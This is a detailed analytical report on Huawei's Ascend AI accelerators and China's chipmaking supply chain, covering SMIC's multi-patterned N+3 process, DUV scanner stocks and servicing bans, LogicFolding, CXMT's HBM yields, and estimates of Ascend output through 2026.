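The dimensions of N+3 suggest it is hard to manufacture. The fins and the finest wires need quadruple patterning, and the next two wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nanometres, need double patterning. N6's wiring needs at most double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner also found that N+3's finest wires alternate in width between about 21.5 and 24 nanometres, the kind of unevenness that repeated patterning causes.

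Neither teardown firm has published a yield for N+3, though the TechInsights analyst expected "significant yield challenges". The Kirin 9030's die measures only about 140 square millimetres, so Huawei's ability to sell phones with the chip doesn't show that N+3 is good enough for accelerators.

It is also uncertain which Ascend chips use N+3. Epoch AI assigns N+3 to the 950 and the 960, which is due in 2027, and expects the 970 to move to N+4 in 2028. Ahmad and Wagner discuss only what would follow if experience with N+3 carried over to Ascend.

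N+3 remains the most likely process for the 950, though the chip's specifications are inconclusive. By Epoch AI's measure, the 950 does about 6% more computing per square millimetre of compute die than the 910C, whereas N+3 fits 22% more transistors than N+2 into the same area. But Huawei also used some of the 950's area for circuits that make the chip easier to program, so the small gain doesn't rule out N+3.

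Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry. If Hua Hong runs them, sanctions on SMIC alone would become less effective, but Hua Hong would need the same kinds of imported machines.

N+4 would be harder still, because at least one more wiring layer would need quadruple patterning. *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that experts think further gains with DUV are unlikely to be economically viable. Cost might not stop a government that badly wants AI chips. Low yields and slow production matter more to it, because they reduce the number of chips it gets.

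### Imported machines

Chinese factories print their most advanced processors, including Ascends, with ASML's DUV scanners, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reports that the factories bought most of these scanners before the export controls or second-hand from other countries. In November 2026, an anonymous engineer who reports 30 years of experience in lithography estimated in *Lithography War* that China had about 350 advanced immersion scanners, worth more than $25 billion (@lithos_graphein, 2026).

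Those scanners also serve memory factories and older processes, and SMIC's advanced lines may need only a small share of them. As an illustration, if a scanner exposed 200 wafers an hour, ran 80% of the time and had to expose each N+3 wafer 60 times, it could support about 1,900 wafers a month. The 60,000 a month that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026 would then need about 31 scanners, or about 63 if each wafer needed 120 exposures.

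Multi-patterning also requires more deposition and etching. The main suppliers of machines for these steps include Lam Research and Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Another American company, KLA, makes machines that measure alignment and find defects.

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the spare parts and servicing that American companies can provide to advanced Chinese factories. The restrictions did not stop SMIC from making the Kirin 9000S in 2023 and the Kirin 9030 in 2025. This only partly shows how SMIC would cope with a full cut-off, because it reportedly kept acquiring American machines, and ASML could still service many of its scanners. In April 2024, the Biden administration was pressing the Netherlands to end that servicing, according to Fortune (2024).

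Chinese companies have also stockpiled new machines. TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* says that CXMT and YMTC, two large Chinese memory makers, reportedly have enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. That would protect their growth from a sales ban, but the machines would still need parts and servicing once they are running.

### Chinese-made scanners

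The leading Chinese alternative is an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company. SMIC was testing it in September 2025, when *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (van Gerven, 2025) described it as a machine for 28nm chips that could make 7nm chips with multi-patterning. A year later, SMIC and Huawei were still testing it on chips less complex than AI processors, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026).

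Reports differ on how many of these machines will be made. The Financial Times' sources expected Yuliangsheng to produce 12 by the end of 2026. Reuters had reported that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, had a target of about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Aishengna had taken over teams from Yuliangsheng and from SMEE, an older Chinese scanner maker, so the two figures may overlap and adding them could count some machines twice. DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (2026) mentions reports in July that a Chinese immersion scanner had entered mass production, but in September Chinese factories still relied on ASML for their output.

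If Yuliangsheng delivers 12 scanners and each is half as productive as the ASML machine in the illustration above, they could support about 11,500 wafers a month, more than half of the 20,000 that Patel and colleagues allot to Ascend in their baseline. However, nobody has shown that these scanners can align N+3's layers accurately enough. TNW cites an estimate by the Swiss bank UBS that Chinese lithography is roughly where ASML was in 2004. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, expects Chinese scanners to take several years to approach ASML's productivity.

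Yuliangsheng's scanners also contain foreign parts. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the projection lenses come from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry insiders said such lenses could be bought second-hand in China. Light sources are the other weak point, because Japan's Gigaphoton and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate the market and such powerful sources are difficult to keep stable. Huawei has invested in Chinese makers of both, but until they succeed, Chinese scanners may still depend on parts that foreigners could withhold.

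The evidence for Chinese EUV machines is weaker. In *China's EUV breakthrough*, Li relayed reports that Huawei was testing one in Dongguan, with trial production planned for the third quarter of 2025 and a wider rollout in 2026. TrendForce reports that SiCarrier, the toolmaker linked to Huawei, also has an EUV project, code-named Mount Everest. Neither report shows that a Chinese factory has used EUV to make chips, and Epoch AI still does not expect advanced Chinese lithography machines until after 2030.

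A smuggled machine might speed up that work. In June 2026 the American government told ASML it was concerned that one of the company's top machines might have reached China, according to a Reuters report quoted beneath James's article. In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) responded that China could gain little by copying such a machine.

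### What would happen if ASML stopped servicing its scanners

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would restrict the supply of immersion scanners to all of China. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) reports that the bill also covers support for machines already delivered and gives allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. According to @lithos_graphein, only the Senate's version would end servicing.

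Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that congressional leaders agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, and that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on December 3, 2026. Congress had not yet passed the package. The Dutch government objects to the measure. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet People's Daily Online, quotes Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten calling it "extremely unwise". IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

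If the bill became law at the end of 2026 with the servicing ban intact, the 150 days would run until about the end of May 2027. After that, factories would have to rely on their own engineers, stored parts and any parts they could buy second-hand. There is no public estimate of how quickly output would fall, but factories would probably face other problems before they ran short of scanners. If China lost a tenth of its remaining scanners each year, its 350 would fall to about 207 after five years. That is more than three times the 63 in the higher illustration, so factories could strip some scanners for parts and keep the advanced lines running.

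Precision could suffer sooner, because scanners need regular adjustment and N+3 leaves little room for error. If poorer alignment doubled the number of defects, the yield of a chip the size of the Kirin 9020 would fall from 70% to 49%, and the yield of the Ascend 950's die from 35% to 12%. Huawei would lose about two-thirds of its new accelerator dies but less than a third of its phone chips. Production could also stop abruptly if a part that nobody in China can make or repair, such as a light source, failed in many scanners at once.

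@lithos_graphein argues that a servicing ban would help China in the long run. Once ASML left, Shanghai Aishengna could service the scanners, take them apart and collect the data they generate. ASML uses that data to improve its designs, and even the factories can't see it. The engineer also thinks that selling China some immersion scanners keeps local competitors out, since even Nikon, whose machines are as good as ASML's, can't get them into advanced factories. Lin similarly says that restrictions could push Chinese factories to work more closely with local scanner makers, whose machines could then improve much faster than expected.

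This is a good argument that a servicing ban would give Chinese toolmakers more customers and more access, but a weaker one that they would soon match ASML, because they would still have to make the lenses and light sources. The ban could therefore reduce Chinese output for several years and still leave China more independent afterwards.

### LogicFolding

Huawei's plan for getting past SMIC's limits is LogicFolding, which divides a circuit between two or more layers of silicon and stacks them. The layers need far more connections than the solder bumps in an HBM stack can provide, so LogicFolding uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper. In its usual form, it works as follows:

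1. The factory makes two wafers, each with part of the circuit, and covers each one with a layer of insulator that has small copper pads set into it.
2. It polishes both surfaces until they are extremely flat, with the pads very slightly below the insulator.
3. It turns one wafer over, aligns the two sets of pads and presses the wafers together, so that the insulating surfaces stick.
4. It heats the wafers. The copper expands more than the insulator, and the facing pads meet and fuse.
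5. It thins one wafer from the back and adds connections for power and data.

Solder bumps 40 micrometres apart allow 625 connections per square millimetre, while copper pads 2 micrometres apart allow 250,000. That is enough for signals to cross between layers in the middle of a calculation. A signal that would have travelled a long way across one die can take a short vertical path instead, which saves time and power. Stacking memory directly on logic could also increase memory bandwidth, because data could cross the whole face of the die instead of only its edges.

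Huawei has started with a phone chip for 2026, a Kirin with two partly folded layers. Huawei says folding raised density by 54%. It also reports 41% lower power and a 13% higher peak clock speed, but Epoch AI points out that the power and speed figures come from two different settings, so the chip can't deliver both at once.

Huawei's density figures are flattering because it divides the number of transistors in all layers by the area of one layer. It aims to match a 1.4nm process on this measure by 2031. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that, by the same method, an AMD accelerator with stacked dies already reaches 460 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026, compared with 295 million for Huawei's 2031 target.

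Folding also does not create more silicon. At Epoch AI's assumed defect density, 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work. If Huawei split the same circuit between two layers of 200 square millimetres, each layer would work 59% of the time, and both would work

0.59 × 0.59 ≈ 35%

of the time. The circuit would use the same total area of silicon and have the same yield, before any losses in bonding. Folding can make each accelerator faster or more efficient, but it can't make up for a shortage of wafers.

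To fit more computing power into each package, Huawei would have to stack larger dies. Two layers of 400 square millimetres would both work only 12% of the time. Epoch AI puts the figure at about 1% for two 800-square-millimetre layers, compared with half for two layers the size of a Kirin. A factory could avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones, but Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mainly on bonding whole wafers, which joins some good dies to bad ones. Testing would also be difficult because each layer may contain only part of a working circuit.

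Heat is another obstacle for accelerators. A phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend uses hundreds. In a stack, heat from the layer farther from the cooler has to pass through the other layer, which also produces heat. YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for its memory chips, but those run cooler than logic chips and tolerate defects better.

For these reasons, Huawei plans to improve the process on several generations of phone chips first. The first Ascend chip on its roadmap to use folding is the 990, in 2030, after the 950, 960, 970 and 980. Epoch AI treats 2030 as the earliest likely date, and meeting that date still depends on progress in yield and design software. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship accelerators with stacked logic in 2028, made on a much denser TSMC process.

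LogicFolding also relies on foreign machines, though most of them are easier for China to buy than scanners. The main bonder suppliers are Austria's EV Group and the Dutch firm Besi, and export controls do not cover their machines. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers accounted for roughly 27% of Besi's sales in early 2025 and 45% by the end of the year. The Chinese chip equipment maker Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonder in March 2026. Stacks of three or more layers would be harder for China to make independently. They would need more vertical connections through the silicon, and export controls already cover some of the etching and deposition machines used to make those connections.

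## 2026: The Ascend 950 and the first Chinese-made HBM

Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip before 2030, so it had to build its accelerator for 2026, the Ascend 950, mostly from what Chinese factories could already make. Smaller compute dies helped offset SMIC's low yields. To cope with the memory shortage, Huawei paired one compute design with either of two kinds of memory, probably only one of which is true HBM.

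### One compute design, two memories

Huawei announced both versions in September 2025. The 950PR is for prefill, in which a model processes the prompt. The 950DT is for training and for decode, in which the model generates its answer.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Prefill | Decode and training |
| 8-bit operations a second | 1 quadrillion | 1 quadrillion |
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | Up to 144 GB |
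| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Huawei's name for the memory | HiBL 1.0 | HiZQ 2.0 |
| Planned launch | First quarter of 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Type of memory (Epoch AI's inference) | Probably not HBM | HBM |
| Source of memory (Epoch AI's inference) | Probably CXMT | CXMT, XMC and smugglers |

A rough calculation shows how much the 950DT's faster memory could speed up decode. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 32 GB. The 950PR needs 20 milliseconds to read all of it, and the 950DT needs 8. Since decode reads the whole model once per token, a single user could get at most 50 tokens a second from the 950PR and 125 from the 950DT.

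In prefill, the two versions would perform almost equally. A prompt of 4,000 tokens needs about 256 trillion operations, which take 256 milliseconds on either version. The chip can read the parameters while it calculates, so memory would slow the 950PR only if it processed fewer than about 310 tokens at a time.

Splitting the work has drawbacks. After prefill, the 950PR has to send the key-value cache, its stored results for the prompt, to a 950DT. Customers also need the two versions in the right proportion. Those who can't get enough 950DTs can run decode on the 950PR, but at no more than 40% of the 950DT's speed.

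Epoch AI reports that the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. Huawei was therefore making a new accelerator months before any Chinese company made HBM in quantity.

### HiBL and HiZQ

Huawei describes HiBL and HiZQ as its own memory designs and presents HiBL as a low-cost form of HBM. It has published their capacity and bandwidth but has not said who makes them, so analysts have had to infer the manufacturers.

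Epoch AI has several reasons to doubt that HiBL is HBM. A purported photograph of the 950PR shows two compute dies in the middle, with what appear to be input and output dies on either side. The memory modules lie above and below, too far from the compute dies for HBM. At the start of 2026, CXMT was also making too little HBM to supply hundreds of thousands of accelerators, but it was making meaningful amounts of LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones. Epoch AI thinks HiBL could also be something between LPDDR and HBM that CXMT designed specially for Huawei, since a memory with one maker and one customer doesn't have to follow an industry standard.

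The low bandwidth is weaker evidence, because four stacks as fast as Samsung's HBM2E would also deliver 1.6 terabytes a second. To reach 128 GB, though, each stack would have to hold 32 GB, twice as much as Samsung's. A teardown would settle the question.

HiZQ is almost certainly HBM, because other kinds of memory could hardly deliver 4 terabytes a second within one package. Its manufacturer is less clear. Epoch AI's model for 2026 assumes that about three-quarters of the 950DTs use memory from CXMT and XMC and the rest use smuggled memory. That split is based on supply estimates, not chip teardowns. Downing's report that Huawei was shipping its own HBM by late November is consistent with a launch on schedule, but it doesn't identify the memory's manufacturer.

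### How CXMT learned to make memory

CXMT, the most likely supplier of both memories, began in 2016 as a venture between the city of Hefei and the chip entrepreneur Zhu Yiming. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces its technology to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. A Canadian-owned patent company bought about 7,000 of Qimonda's patents and applications, and in 2019 it licensed a large set of DRAM patents to CXMT. CXMT's leaders have said publicly that they obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents.

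The main thing CXMT took from Qimonda was the design of the memory cell. In each cell, a transistor opens and closes the path to the capacitor that holds the charge. Qimonda sank the line that controls the transistor into a trench instead of running it across the surface. This shrinks the cell's area from eight units to six, where a unit is the square of the smallest feature width the process can print, so about a third more cells fit in the same space. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all use this design today.

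CXMT could not learn everything about mass production from patents and documents, so it also hired experienced people. One was Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years developing memory at Qimonda and its predecessors. It also recruited Chinese engineers who had worked for American firms, as well as engineers from South Korea and Taiwan. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT. Hefei's state funds paid for about 80% of the first phase of the project and kept investing through nearly a decade of losses before CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025.

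Imported equipment limits CXMT's independence more than the company's foreign origins do, because foreign governments can stop deliveries of machines but can't take back what its engineers have learned.

Until 2026, CXMT used hardly any of its capacity for HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month went to HBM, less than 2%. Ordinary memory brought in about 99% of its revenue that year.

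CXMT had a commercial reason for this. A worldwide shortage had raised memory prices so much that ordinary DRAM earned higher margins than HBM, and CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. Moving wafers to HBM would reduce its profits, especially at low yields. Wang and colleagues expect the government to pressure CXMT into producing more HBM anyway.

### From HBM3 samples to HBM3E production

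In late 2025, CXMT was preparing to make HBM3, the generation before HBM3E. *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* (Han and Li) said that CXMT had reportedly delivered samples made on a 16nm process to Huawei and its partners. According to DIGITIMES, CXMT aimed to start mass-producing HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027.

The HBM3 schedule slipped. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites an industry source who said that the date "keeps being pushed back" and that mass production in 2026 looked unlikely.

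However, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E early, in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes this as risk production, in which a factory starts making a product before it has finished testing and approving it. The trial production began in August 2026. Cambricon and T-Head, Alibaba's chip design arm, were already testing the memory with their processors.

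Later reports differ on the scale of production. On October 28, Reuters reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months (*China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). Downing wrote on November 25 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. On December 5, the investment bank Morgan Stanley said CXMT had started mass production in November, according to 장's *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (2026).

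These accounts may all describe the same production line, since no fixed number of wafers separates limited production from mass production. Memory wafers take months to make and then need stacking and testing, so a line that began mass production in November would contribute to few finished accelerators in 2026. Any CXMT memory in the first 950DTs probably came from the earlier trial runs.

The name "HBM3E" may also flatter the product. One of Reuters' sources said that in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

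That could matter for the 950DT. Standard HBM3E stacks hold 24 GB with eight layers or 36 GB with twelve, so four stacks would give the accelerator either 96 GB, the version Epoch AI uses in its estimates, or the full 144 GB. To reach 4 terabytes a second, each of the four stacks would have to deliver 1 terabyte a second. HBM3 tops out at about 819 gigabytes a second, so four stacks at that speed would supply only 3.3 terabytes a second, the same as in a 910C. Six stacks at HBM3 speed would be enough.

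### How much of CXMT's HBM works

Reuters' two sources put the yield of CXMT's HBM3E at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At a 20% yield, each good stack takes 3.5 times as much wafer as it would at 70%. CXMT went ahead because Chinese accelerator designers could not get enough memory and were already buying foreign HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more.

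Manufacturers can lose HBM at two stages. The front end makes the memory dies on the wafer, and the back end thins, stacks and tests them. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), an article on a Hungarian hardware site, gives a front-end yield of 30% and a back-end yield of 70%. If CXMT tests the dies and stacks only the good ones, the share that ends up in working stacks is

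0.30 × 0.70 = 21%

This matches the low end of Reuters' range, but the evidence for the two separate figures is weak. HardverFokusz.hu cites Reuters, but the Reuters report of October 28 gives only the overall yield. HardverFokusz.hu also wrongly says the back end adds to the front-end yield, when each further step can only reduce it.

If the two figures are right, CXMT loses more memory making the dies than stacking them. A back-end yield of 70% would mean about 95.6% of layers bond successfully in an eight-layer stack (0.956⁸ ≈ 0.70). At the same rate per layer, only about 59% of twelve-layer stacks would work, and the overall yield would fall to 18%. A 144 GB accelerator with four tall stacks would therefore be harder to supply than a 96 GB one with four short stacks.

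In December, Morgan Stanley gave a higher overall figure, about 40%, two days after the Japanese brokerage Nomura estimated a yield of about 25% after final testing. The two firms may be measuring different things. If 40% of CXMT's dies worked and 70% of those survived the back end, the final yield would be 28%, close to Nomura's estimate. CXMT's yield may also have improved since October, because the company had sent customers a second version with changes intended to raise it.

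장 relays a Chinese outlet's comparison with Samsung and SK Hynix, whose yields reportedly started at only 10% to 20% when they began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024. The comparison is uncertain because neither company publishes its yields. It may also be unfair, because more of CXMT's stacks will pass if it accepts ones that run at HBM3 speed.

*長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026) reports that CXMT is aiming for an HBM yield of 50% to 70% in the second quarter of 2027. Raising the yield from 25% to 50% would double its supply of stacks from the same number of wafers.

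CXMT also needs enough stacking capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* warned that stacking could limit Chinese output even if the memory dies were good, because thinned dies warp and new manufacturers take time to improve yields. CXMT is spending 17.1 billion yuan on an HBM stacking and packaging plant in Shanghai. DIGITIMES had expected a packaging plant there by the end of 2025, but the opening slipped to mid-2026 and then to the end of that year.

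### XMC and SwaySure

XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan affiliated with YMTC, is the other Chinese source of HBM in Epoch AI's estimates for the 950DT. YMTC makes flash memory, which keeps its data without power, and joins its wafers using a method called Xtacking. 林 relays South Korean reports that Samsung and SK Hynix recently licensed Xtacking for their flash memory, and that Beijing is drafting export controls on the method.

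The licences are good evidence that Chinese companies are strong in wafer bonding, a technique also used in HBM. But HBM also needs DRAM dies, and YMTC's reputation in flash doesn't show that XMC can get or make enough of them. XMC's contribution to the 950DT is therefore even less certain than CXMT's.

Huawei may also be trying to get memory from factories it has closer ties to. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that SwaySure, a memory company in Shenzhen, had a chip site in the same district as one of Huawei's own and one belonging to SiCarrier, the Huawei-linked toolmaker. People familiar with the ventures said Huawei had helped SwaySure and SiCarrier raise money and had shared staff and technology with them. Huawei denied any link to the two companies.

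Even if the allegations are true, they are about who owns and builds the factories, and a new factory may take years to make good DRAM. Huawei has not said who makes HiZQ, so SwaySure could be a supplier, but Huawei's silence is not evidence that it is.

### Huawei's own HBM design

Huawei is also researching HBM itself. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei will present a design at a semiconductor conference in San Francisco in February 2027. The design's data connections are twice as dense as those in the memory that Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce. It reportedly has 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4, and five bonded layers.

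With more lines, Huawei could get high bandwidth from slower memory. At HBM3's top speed of 6.4 gigabits per second for each line, one stack would deliver

4,096 × 6.4 / 8 ≈ 3,300 gigabytes per second

That is 60% more than an HBM4 stack delivers. The design would therefore suit a company whose suppliers are behind in memory speed. But the interposer and the compute die would have to carry twice as many connections for each stack.

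Five layers also hold less data than eight or twelve. If one of the five is the base die and each of the other four holds 3 GB, as in a 24 GB stack of HBM3E, the stack would hold 12 GB. An accelerator would need twelve such stacks to reach 144 GB.

A conference paper is poor evidence that a product is ready for mass production. Researchers can make a few test stacks and report how fast the working ones run without revealing how many failed, what each cost or how long they would last in a data centre. They may also lack a factory that could make the stacks in volume. TechNode notes that the report did not establish how close Huawei's design is to commercial production.

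The Chinese packaging company JCET has already run into this problem. According to Wccftech, it has an HBM3E design that aims for 960 gigabytes a second but would have to rely on others to manufacture it.

### Speed and price

With either memory, the Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, though the 950DT has comparable memory bandwidth. Because the H100 dates from 2022, Epoch AI concludes that Huawei is about four years behind Nvidia in single-chip performance.

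The 950 is also slower than the 910C by Epoch AI's measure, which multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. The 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and the 910C performs about 780 trillion on 16-bit numbers, so the 950 has about 64% of the 910C's processing power.

Shorter numbers still help in practice. With 4-bit numbers, the 950 reaches 2 quadrillion operations a second. The model's parameters also take up a quarter of the space they would at 16 bits, so the chip can read them in a quarter of the time. Developers have to make sure the model still works well with such imprecise numbers.

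Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, almost seven times as many as the 950. Epoch AI assumes that a B300 costs about $40,000 and a 950DT about $20,000, though it has no authoritative figure for the 950DT. At those prices, the B300's lead shrinks to about 3.4 times as many operations per dollar, and the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. The 950DT would therefore be most competitive in decode, which depends mainly on bandwidth.

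However, the memory shortage is making Chinese accelerators more expensive. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the Chinese designers Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised the prices of current and next-generation chips by 20% to 50%. Bloomberg reported that month that the price of the 950DT had risen by 60%. Even a 50% increase would leave a $20,000 accelerator with a third less bandwidth per dollar than the B300.

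Chinese HBM may not bring prices down soon, since one of Reuters' sources expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign products.

### Large clusters

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system takes up 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 processors in a single rack. Huawei designed its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, to connect up to 8,192 950DT chips. Epoch AI says large systems like these are arguably where Huawei competes best with Nvidia.

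Fast connections matter because a large model is spread over many chips. Each chip calculates its part of a layer, and the chips have to combine their results before starting the next layer. Their arithmetic circuits are idle while they wait for data.

At peak speed, Huawei would need 486 Ascend 950s to match the 4-bit arithmetic of 72 B300s, but only 144 950DTs to match their memory bandwidth. In practice, it would probably need more, because adding chips brings diminishing returns. Suppose one step of a calculation takes 10 milliseconds of arithmetic and 2 milliseconds of communication. Four times as many chips could cut the arithmetic to 2.5 milliseconds. If communication still took 2 milliseconds, the step would take 4.5 milliseconds instead of 12, so the system would be only 2.7 times as fast.

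Large clusters also use a lot of electricity. Patel, Nishball and Xie calculated that CloudMatrix 384 draws about four times the power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system for less than twice the 16-bit arithmetic speed. They thought China could accept this because it has plenty of electricity. But China has much less HBM to spare, and every 950DT added to a cluster needs its own HBM.

### Software, and DeepSeek's experience

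No accelerator runs at its peak speed all the time, but good software reduces the loss. Huawei's programming tools and libraries, called CANN, are far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to fall further below their rated speed than Nvidia's do. If, for example, an H100 ran at 40% of its peak and a 950 at 30%, the 950 would do three-eighths as much work as the H100 instead of half.

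In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to train its next model on Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on Ascend. People familiar with the attempt blamed unstable hardware, slow connections between chips and inferior software. DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for training and Ascend chips for inference (running a finished model for users).

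Training demands more of the whole system than inference does. A large training run can keep thousands of chips working in step for weeks, and one failure can force them all back to the last saved state. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure roughly every four hours. During inference, a failed chip interrupts only the requests that it and the chips working with it are handling.

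DeepSeek made its training attempt before the 950 existed, but in December 2026 it said that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported. This is better evidence of the chip's usefulness than a rated speed, because DeepSeek's service depends on the chips working reliably. However, "substantial" could mean many different shares of the traffic, and success in inference doesn't establish that DeepSeek could train a leading model on the 950. DeepSeek also published the code it uses to run the model on Ascend, which should make it easier for other companies to switch.

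## How many Ascend chips Huawei makes, and forecasts to 2030

Huawei doesn't publish how many accelerators it makes. Estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to 805,000, and those for 2026 from 250,000 to "a few million". Much of the disagreement comes from people counting different things.

### From parts to finished accelerators

Outsiders usually estimate the supply of each part and then look for the scarcest one. For an accelerator with HBM, the calculation is

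units = packaging yield × the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per unit), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per unit) and packaging capacity

Suppose Huawei has 2 million good dies and 5 million HBM stacks for the 910C, which needs two dies and eight stacks. The dies are enough for a million units, but the memory is enough for only 625,000. If 75% of packages work, Huawei gets about 470,000 accelerators. An estimate based on dies alone, with the same packaging yield, would be 750,000, which is 60% too high. Packaging capacity gets less attention than dies or memory. Epoch AI leaves packaging out of its forecasts and notes that the forecasts become upper limits if packaging or compute dies turn out to be scarcer than memory.

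SMIC and the packaging firms need about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished Ascend chip, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware. Chips finished in 2026 would therefore have started as wafers between about May 2025 and April 2026. A factory that opened in the summer of 2026 would add almost nothing to that year's output.

Counting dies instead of units can more than double a figure. In September 2025, a Bloomberg report carried in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* said that Huawei planned to raise output to as many as 1.6 million dies in 2026. They were for 600,000 910Cs, with two dies each, and 100,000 units of a newer accelerator with four:

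600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4 = 1.6 million dies

That is only 700,000 accelerators. The plan also included dies Huawei already had in stock, so it doesn't show how many dies SMIC would make that year. The newer accelerator was probably the 950DT, which has only two compute dies, so the four dies may include some that only move data in and out of the package.

### Estimates for 2025

The lowest estimate came from the US government. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported the figure as "just 200,000", presenting his upper limit as a prediction.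 The official record, the House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (2025), shows that the hearing was about the budget of Kessler's own bureau. This gave him a reason to present the controls as effective, though he also warned lawmakers against a "false sense of security".

Three months later, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is almost the same, at 800,000, but it is not fully independent, because Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis, the firm Patel founded, for some of its data on memory.

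The gap may exist because Kessler counted only accelerators with SMIC dies, while Patel and colleagues also included those with TSMC dies from the die bank. Making 200,000 910Cs would take 400,000 good dies, which is within the range of SMIC output that the shipment figures allow. Kessler's figure could also have come from Huawei's sales plans. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei had told customers that it was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025 and was reserving about 100,000 more, mainly for its own cloud business. Kessler's wording fits either explanation.

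The Bloomberg report is also hard to reconcile with the higher estimates. It gives Huawei up to a million dies for 2025, whereas the mix that Patel and colleagues describe would need

653,000 × 2 + 152,000 ≈ 1.46 million dies

If Huawei made 300,000 910Cs and put the other 400,000 dies into 910Bs, it would have had 700,000 accelerators. That is close to 805,000, but their total computing power would be about 30% lower because more of them would be 910Bs.

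Estimates of Huawei's output are also used to argue about American policy. SemiAnalysis openly supports tighter export controls, and Patel and colleagues call for sanctions on CXMT. Their 2025 figure is four times the US government's, so they don't simply play down Huawei's output. But their low forecast for 2026 supported their claim that China would have no accelerator industry without foreign HBM, and so their case for blocking it.

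In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 accelerator to China. The decision took into account estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in a letter from the House Select Committee on China. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, disputed the estimates and asked for the evidence. Even 2 million 910Cs would need 16 million HBM stacks, more than China's stockpile of foreign HBM. The figure is plausible only as a count of the compute dies that Chinese factories could make, not of finished 910Cs.

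### Huawei's output in 2026, by type of memory

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends. It adds up the accelerators that each supply of memory could support.

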